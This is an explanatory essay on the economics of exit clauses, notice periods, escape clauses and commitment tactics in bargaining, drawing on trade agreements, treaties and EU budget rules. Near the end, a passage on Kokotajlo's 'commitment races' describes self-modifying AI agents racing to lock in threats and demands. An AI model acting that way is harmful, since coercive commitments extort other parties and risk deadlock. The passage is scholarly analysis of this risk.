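A notice period works like an exit fee, except that the contract sets a length of time instead of an amount of money. In Guriev and Kvasov's model, a buyer who leaves has to compensate the seller for the profit it would have made during the notice period. That profit is larger if the seller has invested in cutting its costs, so the compensation rewards investment, unlike a fixed sum. No contract term or notice period is long enough if the investment wears out too fast or mainly benefits the buyer. In the example, this happens once wear and discounting together reach about 17 percent per month.

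The evidence loosely fits this reasoning. Guriev and Kvasov cite Paul Joskow's study of 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities, in which the parties chose longer terms when their investments were more specific to their relationship. Contracts for petroleum coke or aluminium usually last 8 to 20 years, with notice periods of 6 months to 2 years. But many things besides investment could explain why notice periods are shorter than contract terms.

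Guriev and Klimenko (2010), in *Duration and Term Structure of Trade Agreements*, extend the argument to governments. They expect a fixed term when trade requires large one-off investments specialised in a single uniform good, because the parties can later decide whether they need to invest more. When investments are gradual and benefit several industries, overinvestment is less of a risk, and they expect an evergreen agreement with notice or an escape clause. They report that data on American trade agreements are consistent with both predictions.

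### Learning who gains

Governments may also choose a limited term because they don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits. Barbara Koremenos modelled this in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). In her model shocks persist, so a government that does badly expects to go on doing badly and wants to renegotiate. The parties can agree in advance to try the arrangement for a while, learn how it works, and then adjust it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how uncertain they are and how much renegotiation costs.

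A longer trial gives the parties more information about whether the terms are balanced, but it also delays any correction. In an invented example, an agreement runs for 24 periods and favours one side by an unknown amount. The expected loss from this imbalance (its average squared size) is 1 per period. Each period gives both sides a noisy reading of the imbalance, and they can correct the terms once. If the variance of the noise is also 1, they should renegotiate after 4 periods, which cuts the total expected loss from 24 to 8. If the variance is 3, they should wait 6 periods, and the loss is 12. Parties who find it harder to tell bad luck from a bad deal therefore need a longer trial.

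Koremenos applied her model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty, but countries such as West Germany and Italy were reluctant to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons without knowing what they would lose by it. The treaty took effect in 1970 and required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

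In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested the theory on a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that governments were more likely to set a fixed term when they were more uncertain about the agreement's consequences. A random sample tests the theory much better than a handful of chosen cases would, though someone still has to judge how uncertain negotiators were about each subject.

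### Length and who joins

The length of an agreement can also affect how many countries sign it, as Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad showed for climate agreements in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016). Countries in their model cut emissions and invest in green technology. If a treaty could specify both, its members would invest properly, but most countries would stay outside and benefit from the members' efforts.

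Countries have a strong incentive to stay outside an agreement, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every country benefits equally from each unit of emissions cut, and the cost of cutting rises with the square of the amount. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, and each member of a ten-country agreement cuts 10. If one member leaves and the other nine cut 9 units each, the country that left is better off. By the same reasoning, no agreement with more than three members is stable.

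Battaglini and Harstad found that the result can change when the treaty covers emissions but not investment. Countries then invest too little before each negotiation, because a country with better technology will have to accept deeper cuts. A long agreement postpones this problem. If a country leaves a large coalition, the others may prefer a short agreement so that they can negotiate again when it returns. Until then, they invest and cut less, which hurts the country that left. In the ten-country example, leaving is not worthwhile if it reduces the others' cuts from 9 units each to fewer than 5.5.

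The hold-up that long contracts are meant to prevent helps keep the coalition together only if the remaining members would rather wait for a missing country than sign a long agreement without it. Otherwise, the threat of hold-up does not deter a country from leaving.

### The last period

When the parties have no court to enforce their agreement, a final period that everyone can foresee can make cooperation fail from the start. In the worked example, the parties have no future cooperation to lose in that period, so both suspend regardless of how tempted they are, and neither pays the exit price. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

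The parties can avoid this if they expect to renew the agreement and make renewal depend on good conduct. With a burned price of 5, δ = 0.9 and a four-period term, a party in an emergency will pay in the last period if it thinks renewal is at least 44 percent likely. The parties can also renew before the term runs out, or leave the end date uncertain. In the example, an agreement with no fixed end survives as long as the chance that outside events end it in any given period is no more than about 27 percent.

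Without a court, requiring notice does not solve the problem. Once one party gives notice, both know when the agreement will end, so neither has a reason to provide the service during the notice period. Guriev and Kvasov's contracts work even when the end date is known, but only because a court can enforce the service and its timing.

### Ending the contract and making a new offer

The parties can also settle in advance what happens if the terms prove unsuitable. Tangerås and Gick (2023), in *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment*, study a clause that lets one party cancel the contract and receive a new offer. They call it an escape clause, although it ends the contract for good instead of suspending an obligation. Under the Swedish Electricity Act, for instance, a network owner may ask for a higher revenue cap if circumstances warrant a substantial increase. If the conditions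 are met, the regulator must issue a modified cap, but the law does not restrict its level.

Such a clause is useful when a regulator cannot write a separate contract for every possible cost. As an illustration, suppose that the regulator values output q at 10q − q²/2 and counts half of the firm's profit as a benefit. The firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and only the firm knows which. With Tangerås and Gick's formulas, the best arrangements are:

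| Arrangement | Output if cost is low | Output if cost is high | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract for everyone | 6.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| One contract, or cancel and receive a new offer | 8 | 6 | 22.0 |
| Two contracts written in advance | 8 | 5 | 22.25 |

In the middle arrangement, the contract pays 28 for 8 units. A high-cost firm would lose 4, so it cancels. The regulator then knows the firm's costs are high and offers 24 for 6 units, which just covers them. A low-cost firm would earn 12 either way, so it has no reason to cancel.

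The new offer is worse than a contract written in advance because the regulator no longer has a reason to restrict the quantity. In advance, it would limit a high-cost firm to 5 units, which makes pretending to have high costs less attractive and cuts a low-cost firm's profit from 12 to 10. Once the firm has cancelled, the regulator asks for 6 units. Tangerås and Gick conclude that the scope of the clause should balance a better fit against this loss. In the example, the clause is better than writing two contracts in advance only if writing a contract costs more than 0.5, because with the clause the regulator writes the second contract only when it needs one.

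If the regulator left all terms to later offers, a firm that admitted to low costs would receive an offer that just covered them, so it would sometimes hide that its costs were low. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The regulator avoids it by promising the low-cost contract in advance and reopening only the high-cost contract.

### When to commit at all

*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) compares commitment to an irreversible investment, because a party that waits can still commit later but may be unable to undo a commitment once it is made. In the model, a government sees a shock to output each year, then decides whether to adopt a permanent rule of zero inflation or keep its discretion.

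With their figures, the rule is better on average, with an expected loss of 2 per year against about 2.17 under discretion. Discretion is better only in years when the shock exceeds about 1.22 in either direction. A government that had to choose once and for all would adopt the rule in every state they consider. A government that can wait adopts it only if the current shock is below 1.02. At a shock of 1.1, it keeps discretion even though the rule would be better that year, because adopting the rule would leave it without discretion if a larger shock came later. More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the variance of the shocks is 10 percent higher, the share of years in which the government waits rises from 30 to 35 percent.

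These delays are short. The chance that the government goes five years without committing is only 0.25 percent, partly because shocks in the model are independent from year to year. Haubrich and Ritter expect longer delays where shocks persist and discretion remains useful.

Haubrich and Ritter also consider a government that can abandon the rule, where adopting and dropping it each carry a cost. The government adopts the rule when shocks are small and drops it only when they are very large. In between, it keeps whatever policy it already has, so two governments facing the same conditions may act differently because their existing policies differ. They interpret the gold standard this way. The United States left it during the Civil War, and Congress did not commit to a return until 1875, when it set a deadline of 1879.

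In their calculations, the cost of abandoning the rule hardly affects the government's decision to adopt it, because the government rarely expects to abandon it. The claim that negotiators concede more readily when they can escape later is therefore most plausible for commitments they think they may well have to break.

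## Do real agreements price exit as the models say?

The models predict that governments will promise more when they have a way out, and will use it less often when it is more costly. Most of the evidence comes from trade.

### Do governments with an exit promise more?

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation*, tested the first prediction on antidumping duties, which they regard as the WTO's chief form of flexibility. A government can impose these duties only if it has a domestic antidumping procedure, so they asked whether countries with one make deeper commitments than countries without.

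Simply comparing countries that have an antidumping law with those that don't would mislead. In an invented example, half of all governments favour free trade and accept tariff ceilings of 10 percent, while the other half insist on 30 percent. If 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second have an antidumping law, ceilings average 14 percent in countries with the law and 26 percent in the others, even though the law has no effect on ceilings.

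Only members of the WTO have its tariff ceilings, and members are not a random sample of countries. Joining also makes a country more likely to set up an antidumping procedure, so membership and procedures affect each other. Kucik and Reinhardt used a statistical model that allows for these problems and still found that countries with a procedure were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accept tighter tariff ceilings and charge lower tariffs.

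This is better evidence than the case studies, but corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about why countries adopt the law. Ideally, they would use an influence on adoption that does not otherwise affect tariffs, which is hard to find. Governments that have already opened their markets are also more likely to adopt an antidumping law, which fits the theory but could equally mean that they are using the law to reverse that opening.

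The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called this second possibility the Law of Constant Protection, under which a government that reduces one kind of protection introduces another. Pelc notes in *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016) that Bhagwati himself found the law implausible, apparently because world trade had become much freer over the second half of the twentieth century.

Lower tariffs don't settle the question, because the usual tariff figures leave out antidumping duties. If a government cuts its average tariff from 10 to 6 percent and then puts antidumping duties of 40 percent on 5 percent of its imports, the duties add 2 points to the average and reverse half of the cut. The same duties on 10 percent of imports would reverse all of it.

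The history of trade negotiations also supports the first prediction, though less firmly. Rosendorff and Milner report that antidumping and similar laws were critical issues in the North American Free Trade Agreement talks and the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO. They also cite John Ruggie's argument that governments after the Second World War would not have signed the main economic agreements without domestic safeguards. But negotiators who want an exception have a strong incentive to claim that no deal is possible without it.

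Domestic industry seems to influence what governments ask for. Kucik (2010) studied 330 trade agreements since 1960 in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions* and found that the mix of sectors in a country's economy strongly predicts how its agreements are designed.

Some governments bear costs to obtain flexibility before they use it. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) starts from the large gaps between many WTO members' tariffs and their ceilings, which would let some members more than double their protection overnight. It argues that more flexibility is not always better, since both obtaining and using it are costly.

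An advance payment affects who obtains flexibility, but only an exit price, charged on each use, affects when they use it. If a party in the worked example paid 10 on signing for the right to suspend freely, it would still suspend in every period, because it would already have spent the 10.

### Do governments avoid expensive exits?

A government that used GATT's escape clause owed compensation and had to meet the highest standard of proof of any safeguard. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments used the clause only 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but used antidumping measures, which were less demanding, more than 2,000 times after 1970. That is at least 80 a year, compared with three or four a year for the escape clause. The figures are approximate, since Rosendorff and Milner's annual averages for the clause, 3.9 up to 1984 and 3.2 afterwards, imply nearly 170 uses rather than 150.

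American firms made similar choices. They never filed more than eleven escape clause petitions in a year, whereas petitions for antidumping and countervailing duties (which offset foreign subsidies) averaged 92 a year in the early 1980s. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa, who compiled these figures, thought firms chose the route that was more likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape clause petitions tended to fail because granting one cost the government more. Both explanations are plausible, and the totals can't distinguish between them because the two routes differ in more than cost. For instance, an escape clause tariff is supposed to apply to all exporters, while an antidumping duty can target a few.

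The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards is a better test because, from 1995, it made safeguards less costly to use by generally ruling out retaliation for the first three years. Officials hoped this would draw governments away from antidumping, and Rosendorff and Milner cite the change as a sign that governments deliberately choose how costly exit is.

Safeguards remained rare, as Beshkar and Bond's data showed, although *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular* (Bown 2002) observes that the reduced compensation should have made the clause much more attractive than its predecessor. Kucik and Reinhardt count more than 2,900 antidumping investigations from 1995 to 2006, about nine times as many as for countervailing duties and safeguards. Antidumping has kept growing since then, and *Antidumping protectionism and globalized economies* puts its use at about twice the 1995 level.

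This result fits poorly with a simple reading of the theory, but it makes sense when we consider all the exits together. Lowering the cost of one exit changes nothing while another still costs less, so the reform would also have needed to raise the cost of antidumping.

### Compensation or justification?

The reform may also have removed a penalty that few governments still faced. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reviews a 2009 study by Pelc of how governments used GATT's escape clause. Pelc found that compensation and retaliation became steadily rarer until they "came to play a trivial role". Instead, governments had to show that their circumstances met certain criteria, and others could challenge their claims.

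Under the models, governments would have used the clause all the time if compensation had disappeared and nothing had replaced it. They did not, so something else must have restrained them. Pelc thinks it was the duty to justify the exception, and he regards compensation and justification as alternative ways of preventing abuse. This puts GATT closer to the models of costly verification than to Rosendorff and Milner's model, in which an institution only records who has paid.

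A weakness of requiring justification is that a government can keep its protection in place while others challenge it. In March 2002 the United States imposed emergency tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. Other governments challenged them, and the WTO's appeals body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The European Union threatened retaliation, and the United States withdrew the tariffs in December, after about twenty months.

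WTO rulings generally require a government to change its policy but not to make up for past harm. In the worked example, a party making a false claim under such a system could suspend its service until the ruling and then resume it, gaining an average of 2.5 per period without penalty. The threat of a ruling would shorten false emergencies but not prevent them.

Defenders of the price theory can reply that compensation was only the most visible part of the price, because justification is also expensive. Rosendorff and Milner already count legal costs, the evidence needed to prove injury, and the industry restructuring plans that governments sometimes have to produce. Losing a case can also damage a government's reputation and embarrass it at home.

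The reply has some force, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If anything that discourages a government from using a clause counts as a price, every rarely used clause will count as costly. We can still tell the two accounts apart by what governments argue about. When exit has a price, a party that has paid it doesn't have to give a reason, so the only possible dispute is over payment. If parties must instead justify their exit, they argue over whether the emergency is real, as they did in the steel dispute. In this respect Pelc's account fits the WTO better.

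Legal costs that fall equally on honest and dishonest claims work like a burned price, so in the worked example they would have to reach 5 to stop ordinary suspensions. But a safeguard investigation probably costs little compared with what a tariff is worth to a large industry.

In a later book, Pelc is more modest about what any of these clauses can do. He argues that they are meant to identify genuine necessity and to keep the measures taken during it from spreading, and that they can do little to control a government's behaviour in the meantime.

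### Clauses without compensation

Human rights treaties do not use compensation. Several let a government suspend, or "derogate from", certain rights in a national emergency if it notifies the other members and accepts international review. Lawyers have long feared that repressive governments would abuse these clauses.

Helfer describes a 2011 study of derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007, which he wrote with Emilie Hafner-Burton and Christopher Fariss. Stable democracies with strong courts, where voters could remove the government, were the most likely to derogate. They usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that faced little scrutiny at home seldom derogated, and when they did, they gave less information and renewed the derogation for years. Eric Neumayer found in the same year that autocracies violated rights more during declared emergencies,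 including rights that the treaties do not allow any government to suspend. He found no such increase in democracies.

Rosendorff and Milner's model helps explain this pattern. A party uses the clause only if openly breaking the agreement would leave it worse off. A government that answers to courts and voters faces heavy punishment for an open violation, so it does better to give notice and reasons. A government that nobody can punish doesn't need the clause. Frequent use may therefore be a sign that the obligation binds, and low use can come from governments that ignore it. The punishment here comes from inside the country, whereas in the trade model a trading partner can withdraw its own concessions.

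Rosendorff and Milner also note that several arms control treaties, including the 1972 treaty on antiballistic missiles, had no escape clause. They suggest that domestic pressure on such treaties is less likely to change unexpectedly. The harm from a suspension may be an equally important reason, since parties prefer a rigid promise when that harm exceeds the most a party could gain by suspending.

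Those treaties often allowed withdrawal instead, and withdrawal clauses are common elsewhere. Helfer cites a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau in which 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties had one. Most of these clauses required six or twelve months' notice, and the large majority did not require a reason. A government may therefore have to justify a short suspension but not a permanent departure. Withdrawal still carries a penalty that nobody has to set, because the government loses the benefits of the treaty. Investment treaties often add to this penalty by protecting existing investments for ten to twenty years after withdrawal.

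### Budget limits that voters can override

In fiscal policy, an exception often needs approval. For example, Massachusetts has limited how fast its towns can raise property taxes since 1980, but residents can vote to exceed the limit. Stephen Coate and Ross Milton (2019), in *Optimal Fiscal Limits with Overrides*, study a politician who may want to spend more than the voter does. The voter sets a limit before knowing how much spending will be needed, and the politician can exceed it only with the voter's consent.

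A simplified version shows how this works. Let n be the spending the voter turns out to prefer and L the limit, and suppose that the politician always wants n + 12. The politician makes a single proposal, and if the voter rejects it, the limit applies. With a limit of 100, a voter who prefers 105 will accept up to 110, which is as far above 105 as 100 is below it. The politician therefore proposes 110. A voter who prefers 150 would find 100 so inadequate that the politician can ask for the full 162. When n is below the limit, the politician spends n + 12 or the limit, whichever is lower. In every case, the gap between actual spending and what the voter wants is

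the smaller of |n − L| and 12.

The limit therefore restrains the politician only when the voter's preferred spending, n, is close to it, so it should be set where n is most likely to fall. In the next table, the voter's loss is half the square of the gap. In the first column, n is evenly spread from 50 to 150. In the second, n falls between 90 and 110 in nine years out of ten and between 130 and 170 in the other one.

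| Rule | Average loss, evenly spread needs | Average loss, ordinary years and emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed limit | 60.5 | 69.1 |
| Limit of 100 with overrides | 60.5 | 22.2 |
| The same, with a ceiling on overrides | 49.0 | 19.3 |

Overrides achieve nothing when needs are evenly spread, because the politician asks for as much as the voter will tolerate and so takes the benefit. They help a lot when emergency needs are far above those of ordinary years, which is also when a costly escape clause does best. A ceiling on overrides (138 in the first case and 158 in the second) helps in both cases, because it limits what the politician can demand when the voter is desperate.

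### Europe's escape clauses

The European Union's budget rules combine approval with limits of this kind. Under the general escape clause, all members may depart from their agreed budget plans during a severe downturn. The EU first activated the clause in March 2020, when the pandemic struck, and kept it in force until the end of 2023. The clause set no exit price and no numerical limit on the extra borrowing, requiring only that governments avoid endangering their finances in the medium term.

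Exit without a penalty is consistent with the models when everyone can see the emergency, as in 2020. It is harder to agree on when an emergency has ended. The EU's total output was back to its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021, but the war in Ukraine and high energy prices gave governments a reason to keep the clause active for two more years. In April 2024, new rules replaced much of the framework that the clause had suspended.

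The new rules include a national escape clause for a single country facing exceptional circumstances outside its control. In March 2025 the European Commission invited all members to request it for defence spending. A government that uses it may exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028, if the excess comes from an increase in defence spending since 2021. Over four years this allows extra borrowing of up to 6 percent of GDP. The Council of the European Union approved the clause for fifteen countries in July 2025 and for Germany that October. France, Italy and Spain were not among the sixteen.

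The cap and the time limit restrict the size of the exit, but they do not make governments weigh each use as a price would. Tying the relief to a kind of spending that others can check is what limits abuse. Governments still have a reason to relabel other spending as defence, and those that had already increased their defence budgets gain room to spend on something else.

Approval by the Council is also a weaker check than approval by Coate and Milton's voter. The voter bears the cost of overspending, whereas ministers from other countries bear only a small part of it, and many of them were requesting the same exception. Financial markets may do more to set a price, since a heavily indebted government that borrows more may have to pay higher interest. This could be why France and Italy did not apply, but there are other possible reasons. Spain, which also did not apply, was already resisting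 large increases in defence spending.

The clause is also an odd fit for the problem, because European governments expect to need larger defence budgets for much longer than four years. In Koremenos's data, escape clauses and fixed terms also appear to solve different problems. Germany met the same need by amending its constitution, which since March 2025 has exempted defence spending above 1 percent of GDP from the national debt limit. Countries using the European clause will have to fit their larger defence budgets back under the ordinary rules from 2029, or persuade the others to extend the exception.

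## What happens when each side sets its own price for backing down?

Two parties set an exit price together to make their promises believable. A bargainer can also act alone, setting a price on giving up its own demand to win a larger share. Schelling explained how this works in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became part of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The forfeit works only if it is at least $4,000, because with a forfeit of $3,000 the seller could still get almost $17,000.

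The strength of the buyer's commitment depends on who would receive the forfeit. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the buyer owed the forfeit to the seller, she could waive it. A forfeit that would be destroyed instead of paid to anyone is therefore more effective in bargaining, and nothing is wasted as long as the other side gives in.

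But the seller can do the same. If she binds herself to $19,000 by letter, and the buyer's letter binding him to $16,000 crosses hers in the post, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

### Committing before the cost is known

Vincent Crawford formalised this argument in 1982. Two bargainers simultaneously choose demands. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns its cost of retreating, or accepting less than it demanded, and then decides whether to stick to its demand. If both stick, they get nothing. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) summarises the result: if a high cost of retreat is unlikely, every equilibrium carries a risk of deadlock.

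A simplified example shows why. Two sides are dividing a pie of 1. Each has a 20 percent chance of finding that retreat is ruinous, and otherwise it can retreat without penalty. If both retreat, they settle midway between their demands. If both demand half, each gets half, but a side that demands two-thirds instead can expect 0.56, because its opponent will probably be able to retreat. If both demand 0.6, each can expect 0.48, with a 4 percent chance of deadlock because neither can retreat. Neither side gains by lowering its own demand to 0.4 to avoid the clash, because it would then get only 0.4.

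If there is at least a 50 percent chance that backing down will be ruinous, a bargainer gains nothing by demanding more than half from an opponent who demands half, so an even split can hold. Bargainers are therefore tempted into conflict when commitments are weak, meaning that this chance is below 50 percent.

### How the price of retreat divides the pie

In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, both sides know the costs from the start, and a bigger retreat costs more. Suppose side 1 pays a for each unit it concedes and side 2 pays b. They demand z₁ and z₂, which together exceed 1, and settle on x for side 1 and 1 − x for side 2. Their payoffs are

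- u₁ = x − a(z₁ − x)
- u₂ = (1 − x) − b(z₂ − (1 − x)).

Muthoo assumes that they reach the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises u₁ × u₂ when deadlock is worth 0 to both. A small increase in x raises u₁ at the rate 1 + a, because side 1 gets more pie and also retreats less. It lowers u₂ at the rate 1 + b. The product is therefore highest when

(1 + a)/u₁ = (1 + b)/u₂.

In equilibrium the demands add up to exactly 1 and nobody retreats, so u₁ = x and u₂ = 1 − x. If the left side of the equation were larger, side 1 could demand more and get it, and if the right side were larger, side 2 could. Substituting gives

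x = (1 + a)/(2 + a + b).

If a is 3 and b is 1, side 1 gets 4/6, or two-thirds. An even split would not last, because side 1 could demand 0.6 and the compromise would give it all of that. At two-thirds, it has no reason to ask for more. Demanding another 0.1 would raise its share by only 0.0375, and it would lose 0.1875 by backing down from the remaining 0.0625.

Side 1's exact share depends on how the sides settle a clash. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) replaces the Nash solution with a single choice between sticking to one's demand and accepting the other side's offer. With the same costs, side 1 can then get anything from 0.6 to 0.8. If both costs are ten times higher, the range narrows to 0.73–0.76, and Muthoo's formula gives 0.74.

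Dutta's version also shows how a greedy demand can backfire. Suppose side 2 demands half. If side 1 demands 0.7, side 2 prefers to retreat, since it keeps 0.3 and loses only 0.2 as a penalty. If side 1 demands 0.9, side 2 would keep 0.1 and lose 0.4, so it holds firm. Side 1 would also end up worse off by retreating, so they deadlock.

### Why each side sets the price too high

Side 1's share rises with a, its price for backing down, so it wants that price to be high. Side 2 wants the same for itself. The next table uses Muthoo's formula, and the last column shows what the two sides keep if each mistakenly demands 0.1 too much.

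| Side 1's price a | Side 2's price b | Shares | Left after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.42 and 0.21 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.71 and 0.29 | Nothing (deadlock) |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 and 0.50 | Nothing (deadlock) |

A side that raises its price for backing down gains until the other side responds. Once both have raised their prices, they have the same shares as before and much less room for error. If they chose the prices together, they would set both at zero.

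In the worked example, the jointly chosen exit price of 5 deters harmful suspensions, whereas a price that a party sets on its own retreat discourages it from accepting a deal that would benefit both sides. The agreement in that example is worth 5.3 more per period to the two parties together than having none. If they could divide this gain through payments and bargained over it with retreat prices of 3 and 1, one would get about 3.5 and the other 1.8. If they deadlocked, they would lose the whole 5.3 each period.

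### When both demand everything

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in 2008. In their model, each attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with probability q. A side whose attempt fails can still accept whatever the other leaves it. Two flexible sides split the pie evenly.

A side has no reason to commit to half or less, because it could get as much by staying flexible, without the cost of committing. Committing to more than half helps only when the other side has failed to commit, so the best demand is the whole pie. A flexible side gets nothing if its opponent successfully commits to that demand, so it might as well try to commit too. Both sides therefore try, and if each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, they deadlock with probability q².

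| Chance that a commitment succeeds | Chance of deadlock | Expected share of each side |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.375 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

If commitments are certain to succeed, this clash is only one of three possible outcomes. In the other two, one side commits and takes everything while the other stays flexible.

The result depends heavily on neither side seeing what the other is doing. Miettinen's survey in *Bargaining* (2022), edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, reports two later papers in which one side moves first and the other sees its attempt. The first side then leaves enough for the other to prefer staying flexible. If q is 0.8, it can demand 0.875. The sides never deadlock, and the first expects 0.8 and the second 0.2. Even the second, weaker side does slightly better than the 0.18 it would expect if both committed without seeing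 the other's attempt. But the second side has to see the exact demand. If it sees only an imprecise version, the two can clash again.

Deadlock need not be permanent either. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random times and the bargainers can make new ones. Each side holds out in the hope that the other's commitment will lapse first, and this war of attrition delays agreement. Miettinen's survey cites a finding that the chance of an American strike ending stays about the same however long it has lasted, which fits this model. Models in which strikes reveal private information predict that the chance rises over time. Evidence from legal disputes is mixed. The settlement rate rises over time for British health claims but not for injury claims from car accidents.

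In the laboratory, people commit less aggressively than theory predicts. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, let the person receiving an offer set a minimum acceptable offer and a cost for accepting less. Fewer than 40 percent set a cost high enough to make the minimum fully credible, but those who did were more likely to receive better offers.

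In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the person making the offer kept 2 euros and the other got nothing. The other person could therefore have committed to a minimum of 10 euros, but most asked for about half. In later rounds nearly every pair agreed, even when both people could commit, whereas pairs without commitments still lost money to rejected offers. This is encouraging, but commitments always succeeded, so the experiment did not test the uncertainty behind Ellingsen and Miettinen's result. An even split of cash is also an obvious compromise, which many real disputes lack.

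### Leaders who pay at home

Governments can make retreat more damaging to themselves by speaking in public. Schelling described negotiators who make statements designed to arouse a public opinion that will not allow concessions. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 in a model of international crises. In the model, a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down incurs an audience cost, a loss of standing at home, which grows as the crisis continues. Fearon concluded that the side whose leader faces the faster-growing audience cost is less likely to back down. He suggested that this helps democracies signal their intentions, since voters can punish a leader who retreats.

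Suppose war would leave each side 12 worse off than a quiet concession. If one leader's audience cost rises by 3 a week and the other's by 1, the first leader will prefer war to retreat after four weeks, while the second will still prefer to back down. If both costs rise by 3 a week, neither leader will back down after four weeks, and the crisis ends in war.

Miettinen's survey describes a related model by Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, in which a leader's cost is proportional to the concession. The side with the higher relative cost gets more, as in Muthoo's model. But the two sides may still make incompatible demands, and then they must incur audience costs to reach a deal.

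Audience costs are harder to set than the stakes of a bet. Schelling noted that a negotiator who wants to retreat looks for an excuse, such as reinterpreting the original demand, and that the opponent may benefit from helping to find one. If both sides fear a stalemate, they may also agree to negotiate in secret so that neither can stake its reputation on the result.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, worries that AI systems will compete to bind themselves first. Kokotajlo (2019), *The "Commitment Races" problem*, is about "consequentialists", by which he means agents that care only about the consequences of their options and not about how those options arose. Such an agent gives in to a threat if giving in is now the better choice, even if the other side created the situation maliciously. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the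 other. He thinks that building AI systems that can modify themselves may create a race to commit.

The timing of a commitment matters because an agent that commits early knows less about its partner. Suppose the smallest share of the pie the partner will accept is either 0.2 or 0.5, with equal probability. If the agent demands 0.8 at once, half the time there is no deal. If it waits to learn which partner it has, it can make an acceptable demand, but the partner may have committed by then. Schelling noticed that a bargainer also gains an advantage from being unable to receive messages. It is hard to deter because the other side's commitment cannot reach it in time.

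Critics doubt that capable agents would be so easy to exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, has argued that an agent can remove the incentive to commit first. If the agent considers an even split fair and the other side demands 0.6 of the total, the agent accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The other side then expects slightly less than 0.5, so it gains nothing by committing early.

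This policy discourages greed and loses fewer bargains than always refusing would, since most still succeed. But it depends on the two sides having similar ideas of fairness. If one side believes its fair share is 0.6 and the other thinks the first should get only 0.4, the second accepts only two-thirds of the time, so a third of their bargains fail even though neither is trying to exploit the other. The policy also works only if the other side expects it before committing. Kokotajlo is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, partly because an agent may already be caught in a race by the time it can adopt a better way of deciding.

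### Rules that could help

Before either side makes a demand, the two could agree on a price for backing down, ideally zero. The side that expects to have the higher price would lose by this, getting half the pie instead of two-thirds in Muthoo's example. It should still accept if it thinks the chance of deadlock is above 25 percent, because its average share without the agreement would then be less than half.

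A ceiling on self-imposed penalties is less demanding for the parties. If neither may set a penalty above 1, they split the pie evenly and keep most of it after a mistake. But Crawford's result suggests that a ceiling set too high can cause deadlock. Suppose a ceiling reduces the chance of a ruinous retreat in the earlier example from 50 to 40 percent. Bargainers who had settled on an even split would now be tempted to ask for more, and if both demand 0.7, they deadlock 16 percent of the time. The ceiling has to be low enough that retreat is always better than deadlock.

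Ceilings are also hard to enforce because penalties add up. A party limited to a stake of 1 in the negotiation can make a second bet with an outsider or a promise to voters, and if it backs down, it incurs every penalty it has accepted. A ceiling that covers only some of those penalties achieves little.

The parties could instead allow retreat without penalty for a period after a clash. This removes the danger of a ruinous retreat, but each side may hold out until the last moment, hoping the other will retreat first. Cancelling both commitments automatically would avoid this, since an excessive demand would then win nothing. But either side could then cancel the other's commitment by making an absurd demand, so neither could protect itself from extortion by committing in advance to ignore threats.

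Short-lived commitments are a compromise. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, by Miettinen and Perea, the parties take turns making offers, and each commitment has a cost and lasts one round. The parties agree without delay, but the advantage shifts from the first proposer to the responder. Agents that can inspect one another's programs could also make their commitments conditional on each other's.

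The number of parties who have to agree also matters. Miettinen's survey describes his work with Christoph Vanberg on larger groups, where each member can commit to a minimum share for one round. If the group needs unanimity, members may make aggressive commitments that cause delays, which get longer as the group grows. Under majority rule they agree at once, because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much. Two parties cannot use majority rule this way, since any agreement between them has to be unanimous.

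## How have software agents been given a paid way out of contracts?

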